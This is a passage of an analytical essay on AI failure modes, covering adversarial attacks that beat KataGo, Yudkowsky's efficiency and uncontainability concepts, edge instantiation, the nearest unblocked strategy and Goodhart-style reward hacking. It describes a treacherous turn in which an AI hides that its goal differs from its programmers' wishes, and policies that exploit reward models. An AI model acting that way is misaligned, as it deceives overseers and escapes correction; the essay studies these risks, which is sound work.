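In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

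In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks gives little protection against an opponent who can look for others.

Training on positions from the attack again failed to protect KataGo. A new adversary, trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 91% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at 512 visits. It exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The developers added examples of this to the training data as well, but another adversary then beat the network from May 2024 in 56% of games at 65,536 visits by capturing a larger, more oblong ring.

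The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo beat every adversary from earlier rounds. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, and a new one that had not trained against the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. All these adversaries captured rings, but they varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, and what KataGo had learned about one variation did not reliably help it against the next. Tseng and colleagues say that humans find the differences subtle and the variations about equally hard to defend against.

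For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes images differently. They describe the result as the first Go program of this type to play at a professional level, but capturing a ring beat it too. They now suspect that this weakness comes from self-play, which means training a program against itself. A program's copy shares its blind spots, so it is unlikely to set traps that exploit them.

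These results also weaken Yudkowsky's advice to ordinary chess players. The equivalent advice for Go, to assume that KataGo never makes a mistake an amateur could recognise, would be wrong. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring shapes that the programs misjudge, and a person can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. Chess programs may have no comparable weakness. But KataGo had been in public use for years before anyone exploited this one, so not knowing of a weakness is not strong evidence that none exists.

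### Would a superintelligence correct its own mistakes?

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that an AI will correct any bias it knows about, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors left in its own estimates. If people could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

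The proof depends almost entirely on the second assumption. KataGo is much better than people at Go but worse than them at noticing when it has misjudged a ring of stones, so being better at a task does not guarantee being better at spotting one's own errors in it. Someone can define a superintelligence as a system that is better at both, but then the proof only spells out what the definition already implies, and gives no reason to expect that a particular AI, however capable, will meet it.

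Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thinks that even a superintelligence might not be efficient relative to humans. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) proposes that a highly successful agent could have lasting weaknesses that make it choose badly in rare situations but hardly affect its ordinary performance. One of his examples is an agent that judges each choice only by its effects. A very reliable predictor offers the agent two boxes, A and B, and lets it take one. The predictor has already put $3 in the box it expects the agent to leave and a loss of $1 in the box it expects the agent to take.

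Let p be the probability, in the agent's view, that the predictor expected it to take box A. Since its choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, it calculates

value of A = −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p

value of B = 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

The two values always add up to $2, so whatever p is, at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more, and the agent agrees to play. The predictor has foreseen which box the agent will take, so the agent loses $1 in this round and every later one. A person watching could improve on the agent's plan by telling it not to play.

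This thought experiment shows that intelligence and efficiency are separate assumptions, but it doesn't show that a real superintelligence would reason this way or fail to notice its losses. KataGo is better evidence that, in practice, an agent can be intelligent without being efficient, though only within a single game.

### Uncontainable agents and efficient agents

An agent can be uncontainable, efficient, both, or neither, and the table gives an example of each. The observer judging all four programs is an amateur who plays chess and Go casually, knows how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and has learned about the attack on KataGo.

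| | Efficient relative to the amateur | Not efficient relative to the amateur |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncontainable** | A strong chess program, if Yudkowsky's advice to ordinary players is right | KataGo |
| **Containable** | A program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by choosing squares at random |

The amateur cannot imagine all the strategies KataGo might use, but she can recognise one kind of blunder it makes. She can work through everything the perfect tic-tac-toe program might do, but she will never find a better move than the one it plays. She can also easily work through everything the random program might do, and she can often find better moves than it plays.

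A program less competent than people can also be uncontainable without being efficient, if it searches in the unfamiliar way Yudkowsky described. People could improve on many of its plans and still fail to anticipate the next one.

An efficient agent won't necessarily surprise people, even in a rich domain, because the definition requires only that it do at least as well as people can. An agent that always chose the best plan anyone had thought of, and never a better one, would be instrumentally efficient without doing anything unforeseen. But in practice, an agent that never does worse than humans in a rich domain will probably sometimes do better, and then people are likely to find some of its strategies surprising.

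Yudkowsky would put corporations in the same cell as the random tic-tac-toe program. He thinks they are generally containable, because they are made of people and other people can usually imagine what they might do. This is less clear for tasks that many people can share. If a single engineer could never have designed Boeing's best airliner, she probably could not have foreseen all of its design either. Whether a corporation is containable may therefore depend on whether the observer is one person or a group of similar size.

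### The dispute over whether efficiency matters

In the comments on the essay, a critic doubted that efficiency was important to arguments about AI risk. The critic wrote that being epistemically efficient relative to people roughly means being "smarter in every way" than they are, while most discussions are about systems that are smarter in some ways. To the critic, neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seemed to change in kind when a system crosses that line, and the only change was in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The critic concluded that superintelligence in this sense was sufficient for many interesting phenomena but "not a necessary condition for almost anything".

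The critic also thought that the safety problem would be easier if an AI were smarter than people in every way. As a first step, the critic was willing to assume an AI that was epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. The critic didn't explain in the comment why this would help, but one possible reason is that such an AI would not misjudge people's wishes in ways that a graduate could predict. That would prevent harm from misunderstanding, but not a specification failure in which an AI fully understood what its designers wanted and pursued the goal they had given it instead.

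The reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, defended efficiency as something to expect from any system with enough cognitive power. Efficiency also gives people a quick answer when somebody predicts that a very capable AI will act in a way a human could improve on. But he granted that efficiency is "often overpowered as an assumption" for the conclusions people draw from it. An argument that assumes efficiency may therefore still work with a weaker assumption, and refuting the claim that some AI is efficient does not refute every argument that mentions efficiency.

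He then made the stronger claim that an AI that is not efficient in any domain is not relevant, because it could not play chess at a superhuman level. This is hard to reconcile with his own essay, where he describes chess programs as far stronger than any human but not yet efficient relative to experts. KataGo is a clearer counterexample, since it plays Go at a superhuman level but makes mistakes that amateurs can learn to recognise.

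## Which preconditions do the essays state for each failure?

A property of an AI can be needed for a failure to occur, for it to go unnoticed until it is too late, or for it to be severe. The delivery robot that takes the fastest route across a flower bed fails its owner whether or not he expects it to, but if he expects it, he can stop the robot at the gate. Otherwise he loses some flowers, and he would lose much more if the robot weighed ten tonnes and the route went through his house. Yudkowsky doesn't always separate these three kinds of precondition in his essays, but most of his remarks about preconditions concern one of them.

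### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky gives his clearest list of preconditions in Arbital's essay on the nearest unblocked strategy. He names three preconditions for this failure, in which an AI that is forbidden one plan adopts a slightly different version of it.

The AI must be a consequentialist, or must carry out some other search in which the reason for choosing plan X would also favour a similar plan X′. For example, heroin scores well on a goal of human happiness because of its effect on the brain, and cocaine has a similar effect. Penalising heroin leaves that reason for choosing cocaine in place. The AI takes the best option still available, which tends to resemble the one its programmers ruled out. In an early version of the essay, preserved in LessWrong's edit history, Yudkowsky stressed that such an AI has no hidden preference for forbidden options.

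The domain must also be rich, meaning that the options close to the penalised one are too complicated for people to be sure they have described them all. Yudkowsky contrasts this with pure tic-tac-toe, where programmers who penalise playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none works almost like the centre. By contrast, nobody can check every chemical and trick that would work almost like heroin.

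The third condition is that the AI lacks an exact specification of what people value in that domain. Chess players can't identify every good move, but the rules define exactly which positions count as a win, so a program with that goal doesn't need endless patches, whereas happiness has no such rule. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary words make this easy to overlook. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. An instruction to make people happy, but not in any way they would object to, sounds equally simple, and it would work if the AI already had a complete concept of what people object to. Otherwise the programmers can only supply examples, which are unlikely to cover everything, and Yudkowsky expects the failure to recur whenever the AI's options grow after a patch.

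None of these conditions compares the AI's ability with a human's. The first is about how the AI chooses, the third is about its goal, and richness compares people with the domain. A system needs to find only one of the heroin substitutes that its programmers failed to list.

Yudkowsky imagines the pattern in a very weak program, an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board "for strange reasons". If the programmers forbid this, it may well start throwing the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. A casual player could predict this and name a better move, so in these positions the program is neither uncontainable nor efficient relative to that player.

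Yudkowsky offers the queen example as an exception to his point about chess. The program's goal, winning, is exact, but the program pursues it badly by throwing away its queen, so this is not quite a specification failure. It would be one if the programmers had told the program to maximise a points score that gave too much credit for a queen on the edge. In both versions, the patch would fail because it forbids one move without changing whatever made the program favour it.

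In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a program that plays perfectly is efficient relative to everyone, yet the ban on the centre square works because the board has no close substitute for the centre. Efficiency is therefore not enough to produce this failure, and the queen example suggests that it isn't necessary either.

Yudkowsky's one real-world example, businesses that follow only the letter of a new law, also involves no superior intelligence. He grants that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but he thinks their behaviour is what anyone would expect given the preconditions. The people who find loopholes have a motive to look for them, and a legislature can't list every possible practice. As a group, these people are no cleverer than those who draft the laws.

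The condition about search was the main point of dispute with the commenter, Paul, who thought that reasonable people would never rely on improvised penalties. Yudkowsky, who apparently wrote the reply, traced their disagreement to whether relevant advanced agents would be consequentialists or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Paul to answer that approval agents, which are designed to take the actions their overseers would approve of, don't work like that, but he bet that they would do it somewhere too once somebody specified the design in more detail. He then promised to add to the essay that the failure comes from consequentialism, or from bounded maximising, in a rich domain where nobody can precisely code human values. This summary doesn't mention superhuman ability either.

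### Edge instantiation and the cauldron

In the heroin story, the AI becomes smarter before some of its new plans, but others come directly after a patch. The cauldron-filling AI also gets around a patch at once. If its programmers worry about a flood and forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, then in Yudkowsky's telling it promptly builds helpers while moving no more than 50 kilograms itself. The helpers build more helpers, and together they flood the workplace. The AI could already build helpers, so it didn't need to gain any ability after the patch.

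Edge instantiation, the tendency of the best-scoring plan to lie at an extreme, rests on two stated premises. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If so, an AI can be very good at maximising its score without pursuing what its designers intended. The other is the complexity of value, the claim that no short formula captures everything people care about. Arbital compares the search for such a formula to looking for a 1,000-byte program that prints roughly the text of *Hamlet*. If human values were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the most extreme plan would be the best one.

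Neither premise requires an AI to be intelligent. The orthogonality thesis is mainly a reply to people who expect a clever AI to realise that nobody wanted a flood and to act accordingly. A weak program has no model of what its designers wanted, so the question of whether it would care doesn't arise.

The failure also needs some part of the system to push a quantity as far as it will go. The cauldron example shows how little of this is enough. In the simplest version, the score rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets are better than four and the AI floods the room. The obvious repair is the capped goal, where U is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score of a plan π is then

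E[U | π] = 1 × P(full | π) + 0 × P(not full | π) = P(full | π)

where P(full | π) is the probability that the cauldron ends up holding at least four buckets. The cap limits the score but not the effort, because the AI now ranks plans by their probability of success and can nearly always raise that probability a little. The helpers that keep refilling the cauldron raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999. The flood counts for nothing in U, so even this gain of 0.0009 decides the matter.

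A designer might respond by building a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose it accepts every plan for which

E[U | π] ≥ 0.999

Pouring four buckets and stopping passes this test, and so does flooding the room. The satisficer ranks the two plans equally, so the outcome depends on which one it tests first, and the rest of the program determines that order.

Yudkowsky imagines that one of the algorithms that suggest plans minimises disk space (an example he added in a later revision, according to the LessWrong edit history). He doesn't work the example through, but an instruction to keep pouring could take up less space than instructions to count four buckets, check the level and shut down. The algorithm would then suggest the shorter plan, the satisficer would accept it because it scores above 0.999, and the room would flood. One stage would have taken a quantity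 unrelated to water to an extreme, and nothing in the later stage would have ruled out the resulting plan. The essay also describes a satisficer that builds a second AI to maximise the probability of a full cauldron, which is a simple way to get above 0.999 and which the rule doesn't forbid.

This argument shows that a satisficer can end up with an extreme plan, but not that it usually will. If the stage that generates plans favoured familiar ones, the four-bucket plan would come up first and the satisficer would accept it. Yudkowsky worried that designers would have to keep every stage of the program, and every program it builds, from optimising too hard, and he knew of no way to guarantee that.

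The argument doesn't depend on the AI being better than people at planning, or on people being unable to foresee what it will do. Anyone who reads the example can foresee the flood. A robot that can only carry buckets could fail in the same way, by pouring a fifth and sixth bucket in case the cauldron leaked. It would leave a wet floor, whereas an AI that can build helpers might ruin the building.

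That difference fits Yudkowsky's remark that edge instantiation is "much less severe for nonadvanced agents". He doesn't name the advanced-agent property that makes it worse, but he emphasises that advanced agents search larger sets of plans, and more extreme plans become available as the set grows. He also writes that mistakes of this type might not show up in an AI's early stages, or might do so in a harmless form that seems easy to patch. In the second case, the failure has already occurred in a weak system.

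Yudkowsky raises uncontainability when he considers how designers might check a goal. They could try to picture every strategy that would satisfy it and make sure the best one is safe. He considers this "exceptionally untrustworthy" when the AI searches more strategies than they can. His point is that designers might miss an extreme maximum, which exists whether or not they look for it.

Some of the remedies Yudkowsky proposes work by removing a precondition. Designers could build an AI that cares about everything people care about, which would leave no neglected quantity to push to an extreme. Or they could build one that doesn't push anything to an extreme at any stage. They could also build one that avoids large effects in general, which would limit the damage but not prevent every case, since some plans that people would consider bizarre have only small effects.

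### Why designers miss the maximum

The essay on unforeseen maxima doesn't list preconditions, but under its definition a maximum is unforeseen only if the designers didn't think of it. Uncontainability would explain why they missed it, because people who can't hold all of an AI's strategies in mind are likely to overlook some of the best ones.

But people can overlook a plan that they could have foreseen. Schmidhuber didn't think of the device that encrypts strings of ones and zeros when he proposed rewarding compression, yet Yudkowsky thought of it during the question period. Yudkowsky's explanation, which Arbital calls "missing the weird alternative", is that when people ask themselves how a goal might be met, they look for plans that are normal and that they would like to see carried out. On this account, Schmidhuber could have thought of the device but missed it because he was looking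 for plans that appealed to him, such as making art and science.

A related difficulty can remain after someone has pointed out the bad plan. Yudkowsky suggests that people may be so attached to a noble goal that they struggle to accept that an AI could satisfy it in a terrible way, which he calls the "apple pie problem". In that case someone has foreseen the maximum, but the person who decides what to build hasn't taken it seriously.

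If Schmidhuber had foreseen the encryption device, he could have chosen another goal or not built the AI. But if he had built it with the same goal, making the device would still have been its highest-scoring plan. Uncontainability therefore makes designers more likely to go ahead with a bad goal unknowingly, but the goal is bad for other reasons. The failure also requires an AI that can find the plan and carry it out. A weak AI that never finds the device might go on producing art and science, and its designers would have no sign that anything was wrong.

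### What turns good behaviour bad

According to Arbital, a context disaster usually happens when an AI gains options it didn't have during testing. These options typically come from greater intelligence, but Yudkowsky also mentions new material capabilities and release from a confined environment. An AI that can produce smiles only by doing good work might start stretching people's faces into smiles as soon as someone connects it to steel hands. The failure therefore doesn't require the AI to become more intelligent, let alone more intelligent than humans.

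Yudkowsky connects uncontainability to one way the failure can happen. While the AI is under development, its programmers can imagine everything it might do, and they rule out every bad plan they find. Later the AI becomes uncontainable, and its best plan is one they never considered. Its behaviour changes because it has more options, and uncontainability explains why careful programmers didn't foresee the change. The result would have been the same if they had merely forgotten about the steel hands.

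The treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until nobody can stop it, has more demanding preconditions. The AI must recognise, before its programmers do, that its goal differs from what they want. It must predict that they will change its goal if they find out, and care enough about future results to wait. It must also be able to hide the difference, unless a mistake by the programmers hides it. All of this requires a model of the programmers, which the other failures don't require.

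This model doesn't have to be superhuman. Yudkowsky's example is a person who offers to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. Asking the person for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would give you almost no evidence of their honesty, because a con man is about as likely as an altruist to hand them over. Con men manage this with ordinary human intelligence, even if they may be poor at everything else and their victims may be able to think of better ways to run the fraud.

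Arbital's list of advanced-agent properties splits psychological modelling in two. The first is a general ability to model other agents, which Arbital classes as an absolute property and says could lead an AI to expect interference from its programmers and conceal things from them. The second is realistic modelling of human psychology, which Arbital classes as relative to humans and which could let an AI work out what its operators hope to see. A treacherous turn needs enough of this ability to fool whoever is watching, so the level required depends on the watchers and would be lower for an inattentive team.

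The remaining context disasters, which Arbital groups under "revving into the red", need only more computation or heavier optimisation. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that treats simpler universes as more probable. While it has little computing power, it considers only fairly ordinary universes and behaves sensibly. With more power, it also considers vastly larger ones, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects come to dominate its decisions. Its programmers might well fail to anticipate this change, but the extra computation would cause it even if they did anticipate it.

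According to Arbital's list, several context disasters may happen at once if an AI gains abilities faster than people can respond. A slower AI with the same goal could run into the same problems one at a time, giving its programmers a better chance of dealing with each.

### Efficiency as a sufficient condition

Arbital lists efficiency as "a sufficient condition (though not necessary)" for certain abilities, not as a precondition for any of the four failures. An AI that is efficient relative to human civilisation can use any tactic that people can think of, and can anticipate any tactic that they have thought of. If people can see why a strategy such as staying switched on is useful for almost every goal, the AI can see it too. If people can see a strange alternative to the cooperative behaviour they hoped for, the AI can also find it. More generally, the AI has every advanced-agent property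 that a human would qualify for.

"Though not necessary" means an AI might do any of these things without being efficient. The penalty on heroin also fails if an inefficient AI happens to think of cocaine. Efficiency only makes a failure more certain when people can already see how it would happen.

Efficiency is also sufficient, but not necessary, for the ability to deceive that a treacherous turn requires. People can deceive each other, so an AI that is efficient relative to all of humanity could deceive its programmers. An AI that makes many mistakes people could correct might also be able to, as long as it makes few such mistakes about what its programmers believe.

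An AI can be efficient without ever going beyond the best human plan, so efficiency doesn't guarantee that it will find plans nobody has thought of. To judge whether an AI might use a plan they haven't imagined, designers have to consider whether it is uncontainable and how widely it searches.

### A passage missing from the later text

Yudkowsky once connected the four failures directly to AI below human level. In an earlier version of the essay on advanced-agent properties, preserved in LessWrong's edit history, he wrote that an AI can be uncontainable because it searches for a different style of solution, and not only because it searches a larger set. He then considered a "general infrahuman" AI, which can learn many subjects but is still less capable than people. Special safety methods might become relevant even then, if the AI is searching "weird" parts of the space of solutions and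 people therefore can't foresee what it will do in the real world. He wrote that edge instantiation, unforeseen maxima, nearest unblocked strategies and context disasters would already start to arise in this case.

The current version on LessWrong doesn't contain this passage. In its place, Yudkowsky explains "advanced" with the example of an AI that resists being switched off.

The change is hard to date exactly. The old passage was next to a sentence about AlphaGo playing moves that puzzled human champions. The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* describes Lee Sedol's surprise at such moves in his first game against AlphaGo, on 9 March 2016, so the passage was probably still there that month or later. Yudkowsky used the same off-switch example on a companion page dated 16 January 2017, so the rewrite may come from around that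 time, though he could have used the example on either page first.

The later version doesn't contradict the passage. The essay on cognitive uncontainability still includes the possibility that an AI less competent than humans could surprise them by searching where they have difficulty, but the later version no longer explicitly states that such an AI could bring all four failures with it.

Even the old passage removes only the need for superior ability. It keeps uncontainability, since the failures it describes arise because people can't foresee what the AI will do, and it also assumes general intelligence. The preconditions for the nearest unblocked strategy are weaker, since a narrow program whose next move anyone could guess would meet them.

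### The role of each property

The table lists the stated preconditions and the part each human-relative property plays. The last two columns follow from the arguments above, but Yudkowsky doesn't present them in this form. Neither property is necessary for severe harm, since a predictable and clumsy system could do great damage if someone gave it control of dangerous equipment. But both can make harm worse, because people have less chance to prepare for a plan they can't foresee, and an AI that is efficient in every domain would be at least as good as people at getting around attempts to stop it.

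| Failure | Precondition in the essays | Role of uncontainability | Role of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unforeseen maximum** | The AI can find a plan that scores higher than any the designers considered and is worse by their standards | Not needed for the bad maximum to exist. Helps it go unnoticed, though simple oversight can do the same | Not needed to occur. Ensures that the AI won't overlook a better-scoring plan that other people can see |
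| **Edge instantiation** | Orthogonality, complexity of value, and at least one stage that maximises something | Not needed to occur. Makes it unsafe for designers to check the goal in their heads. The wide search behind it can make the result more severe | Not needed to occur. Makes an extreme plan more certain if people can already see that it scores best |
| **Nearest unblocked strategy** | A consequentialist or similar search, a rich domain, and no exact specification of value | Not needed to occur. Helps the next substitute go unnoticed when programmers write a patch | Not needed to occur, and not enough without a rich domain. Ensures that the AI won't miss the best substitute people can see |
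| **Context disaster: more options** | The AI's options widen after testing | Not needed to occur. Helps the new maximum go unnoticed before release | Not needed to occur |
| **Context disaster: treacherous turn** | The AI knows that its goal differs from its programmers' wishes, predicts their response and can hide the difference | Not needed to occur. Makes the eventual plan harder to foresee and prepare for | Sufficient for the ability to deceive if it covers all of humanity and every domain, but not necessary |
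| **Context disaster: revving into the red** | More computation or heavier optimisation leads part of the system into strange behaviour | Not needed to occur. Can help the change go unnoticed in advance | No stated role |

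## How much search does a failure need?

A context disaster of the "more options, more problems" kind occurs when an AI's options widen after testing, but this definition doesn't specify how many options the failure requires. Weak systems are safe from it if the AI has to search more options than any human could, but not if a few dozen are enough. Yudkowsky states the failure semi-formally but gives no numbers, though simple models can supply some.

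### Three inequalities

Arbital uses V for the designers' true values and U for the AI's utility function, as in the definition of the unforeseen maximum. V is zero if the AI is never run, so a positive V means running it did good and a negative V means running it did harm.

At time t, the AI chooses from a narrow set of policies Π₁, and at a later time u it chooses from a wider set Π₂. A policy is a plan of action, and each set contains only those that the AI can understand and invent. Pₜ and Pᵤ are the AI's probabilities at the two times, and Qₜ is the programmers' probabilities at time t. Let a be the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U that the AI has worked out how to achieve, and let b be the corresponding policy in Π₂. The failure occurs when

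E[V | a; Qₜ] > 0

E[V | a; Pₜ] > 0

E[V | b; Pᵤ] < 0

where E[V | a; Qₜ] is the V that someone with probabilities Qₜ should expect if the AI follows policy a. During testing, the programmers and the AI both expect policy a to do good. Later the AI adopts policy b, which by its own estimate does harm. A treacherous turn differs only in the second line, where E[V | a; Pₜ] is below zero because the AI already expects its plan to end badly for the programmers.

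None of the three lines includes the programmers' expectations at time u, so the programmers may foresee policy b. Π₂ must be wider than Π₁, but it can still be small enough for a person to search. How much wider depends on how U and V are related.

### Choosing the best of N options

Even if a measure is right on average, the option with the highest measured score is likely to be one that the measure overrates. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki page *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of a choice between three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

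Since those options are equally good, searching among them achieves nothing. In a more useful model, each option has its own true value V and an independent error X, and its measured score is

U = V + X

V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system takes the best of N options by U. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any score:

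E[V | U] = E[X | U] = U/2

U has a standard deviation of √2, so the best of N scores averages √2 × m(N), where m(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. On average, half of that score is error, so the expected overestimate is m(N)/√2.

| Options searched (N) | Average winning score U | True value V | Overestimate X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
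| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A wider search produces a bigger overestimate, but it also finds a better option. With N options, the probability that the chosen one is worse than average is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is 9% for ten options and 0.1% for a thousand. If the average option does neither good nor harm, more search makes this system safer. A designer who knew the distributions could correct the overestimate by halving every score, and the system would still choose the same option.

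The curse also shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulated figures but confirmed this result.

Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," describes a more serious problem. Yudkowsky's essay *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers for each line of code, so they could earn more by writing longer programs that did nothing extra. The normal model leaves this problem out, because V and X keep the same relationship however hard the system searches.

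Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the two effects, in which an AI that maximises U tends to find places where U is higher than V. He expected it to get worse as the AI searched a larger space, but acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated its exact conditions. He also discussed a counterexample much like the model above. If two quantities are normally distributed and positively correlated, picking the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other.

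### Errors of different sizes

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, ten options are enough for a failure. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are right on average, but a system that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time. It would do so 38% of the time even with just one action of each kind.

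A losing action gets chosen because the estimates for these actions vary so much that one is probably far too high. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which would help here, is to start from a reasonable prior expectation and trust an estimate less the more uncertain it is. But designers would need to know how uncertain each estimate is, and Yudkowsky objects that a wide search would tend to find the options where they had misjudged that uncertainty.

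### Heavy-tailed errors

Errors can also cause problems when they have the same distribution for every option. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

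Suppose an option scores 10. If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10. A high score is therefore good evidence of a good option. Now suppose that V is still standard normal but the probability that X exceeds x is 1/x³. An error of 10 is then one-sixteenth as likely as an error of 5, and a true value of 0 with an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as a true value of 5 with an error of 5. The score is high because the error is large, and the option itself is ordinary.

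With this kind of error, the search doesn't have to be very large for a failure. Among ten options, the largest error is typically about 2 and the best true value averages 1.5, so they are similar in size. Among a thousand options, the error is about 10 and the true value 3.2, so the error is about three times as large. Among a million, the figures are about 100 and 4.9.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version for a system that takes a random option from those scoring at least t, which they note could describe a satisficer. Their theorem has four conditions:

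- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stricter property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is enormous, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions,

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

so a system with an extremely high threshold does no better than one that picks at random. A companion theorem covers errors so light-tailed that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. If V is again independent of X, with a finite mean and no upper limit, its expected value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

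In this theorem, "catastrophic" means that the benefit of searching disappears. Because V and X are independent, a higher V always makes an option more likely to pass the threshold, so the options that pass can't be worse on average than the full set. In a discussion of the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, its authors compare the term to "catastrophic forgetting", where a neural network loses a skill but doesn't become much worse than random at it. By Arbital's standard, the system does harm only if an ordinary option is already harmful.

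The same paper applies this to training language models on human feedback. Developers train one model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train a second with those predictions as its reward. They usually add a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the second model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy earns an average reward as high as you like with a divergence as small as you like. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but occasionally produces an output with an extremely high reward. They prove that this policy exists, but not that training will find it.

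The penalty works much better if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. In that case, the best policy's expected V grows without bound as the developers relax the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. But they think error and true value probably aren't independent in practice, and they give an example where this matters. The true value V is standard normal. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Otherwise the error is zero. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every V, but the highest scores go to options with ordinary true values, since an error of 9 is far more common than a true value of 10. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers have measured true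 performance falling during optimisation.

### Features the goal leaves out

True value can fall below its starting level if the goal omits something that competes for the same resources as the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot that changes the world step by step. People care about L attributes of the world, but the robot's goal includes only some of them.

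One of their examples is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue A, engagement quality B, content diversity C and community well-being D. The total value is A + B + C + D, and limited attention and screen space impose the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Revenue (A) is easy to measure, quality (B) and diversity (C) are hard, and well-being (D) is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality into the goal, so the system maximises A + B. Suppose it starts with A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, for a total of 16. The system raises A and B equally while C and D fall equally, and the total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5. A + B is then 10, and the system keeps raising it until it peaks at about 14.1, where C and D are zero. The total is then also about 14.1, less than at the start.

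If the system had stopped halfway, the designers would have had the best result the constraint allows. They know they care about the attributes that are shrinking and could work out in advance what would happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box and assume only that it eventually maximizes its goal.

Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute included in its goal, and this trade is the mechanism behind edge instantiation.

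This need not be terrible, because the minimum might be acceptable. In the recommender example, the loss ends at zero because negative attributes wouldn't free any more resources. The main theorem covers constraints under which lowering an attribute always frees something. It assumes that value and resource use both rise continuously with every attribute, and it adds two conditions:

- The set of feasible states with a value of at least u is compact for every u. Roughly speaking, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
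- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, for any level of value, however low, the robot is guaranteed to eventually push total value to that level or below if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every continuous goal that rises with the attributes it mentions but omits at least one. Compactness is also necessary, because without it Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a goal and a path for which the guarantee fails.

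Simpler conditions are enough for compactness. It holds if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, the resources needed per unit of the attribute never fall below some positive amount, and the value gained per unit of resources never increases as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. Many goals plausibly meet the last condition. For example, the thousandth hour of watch time is worth less to a user than the first.

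### Which proxies are safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that could never lead a system astray. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If one is the proxy and the other is the true reward, switching from one of these policies to the other raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, and a gain on the proxy never reduces the true reward.

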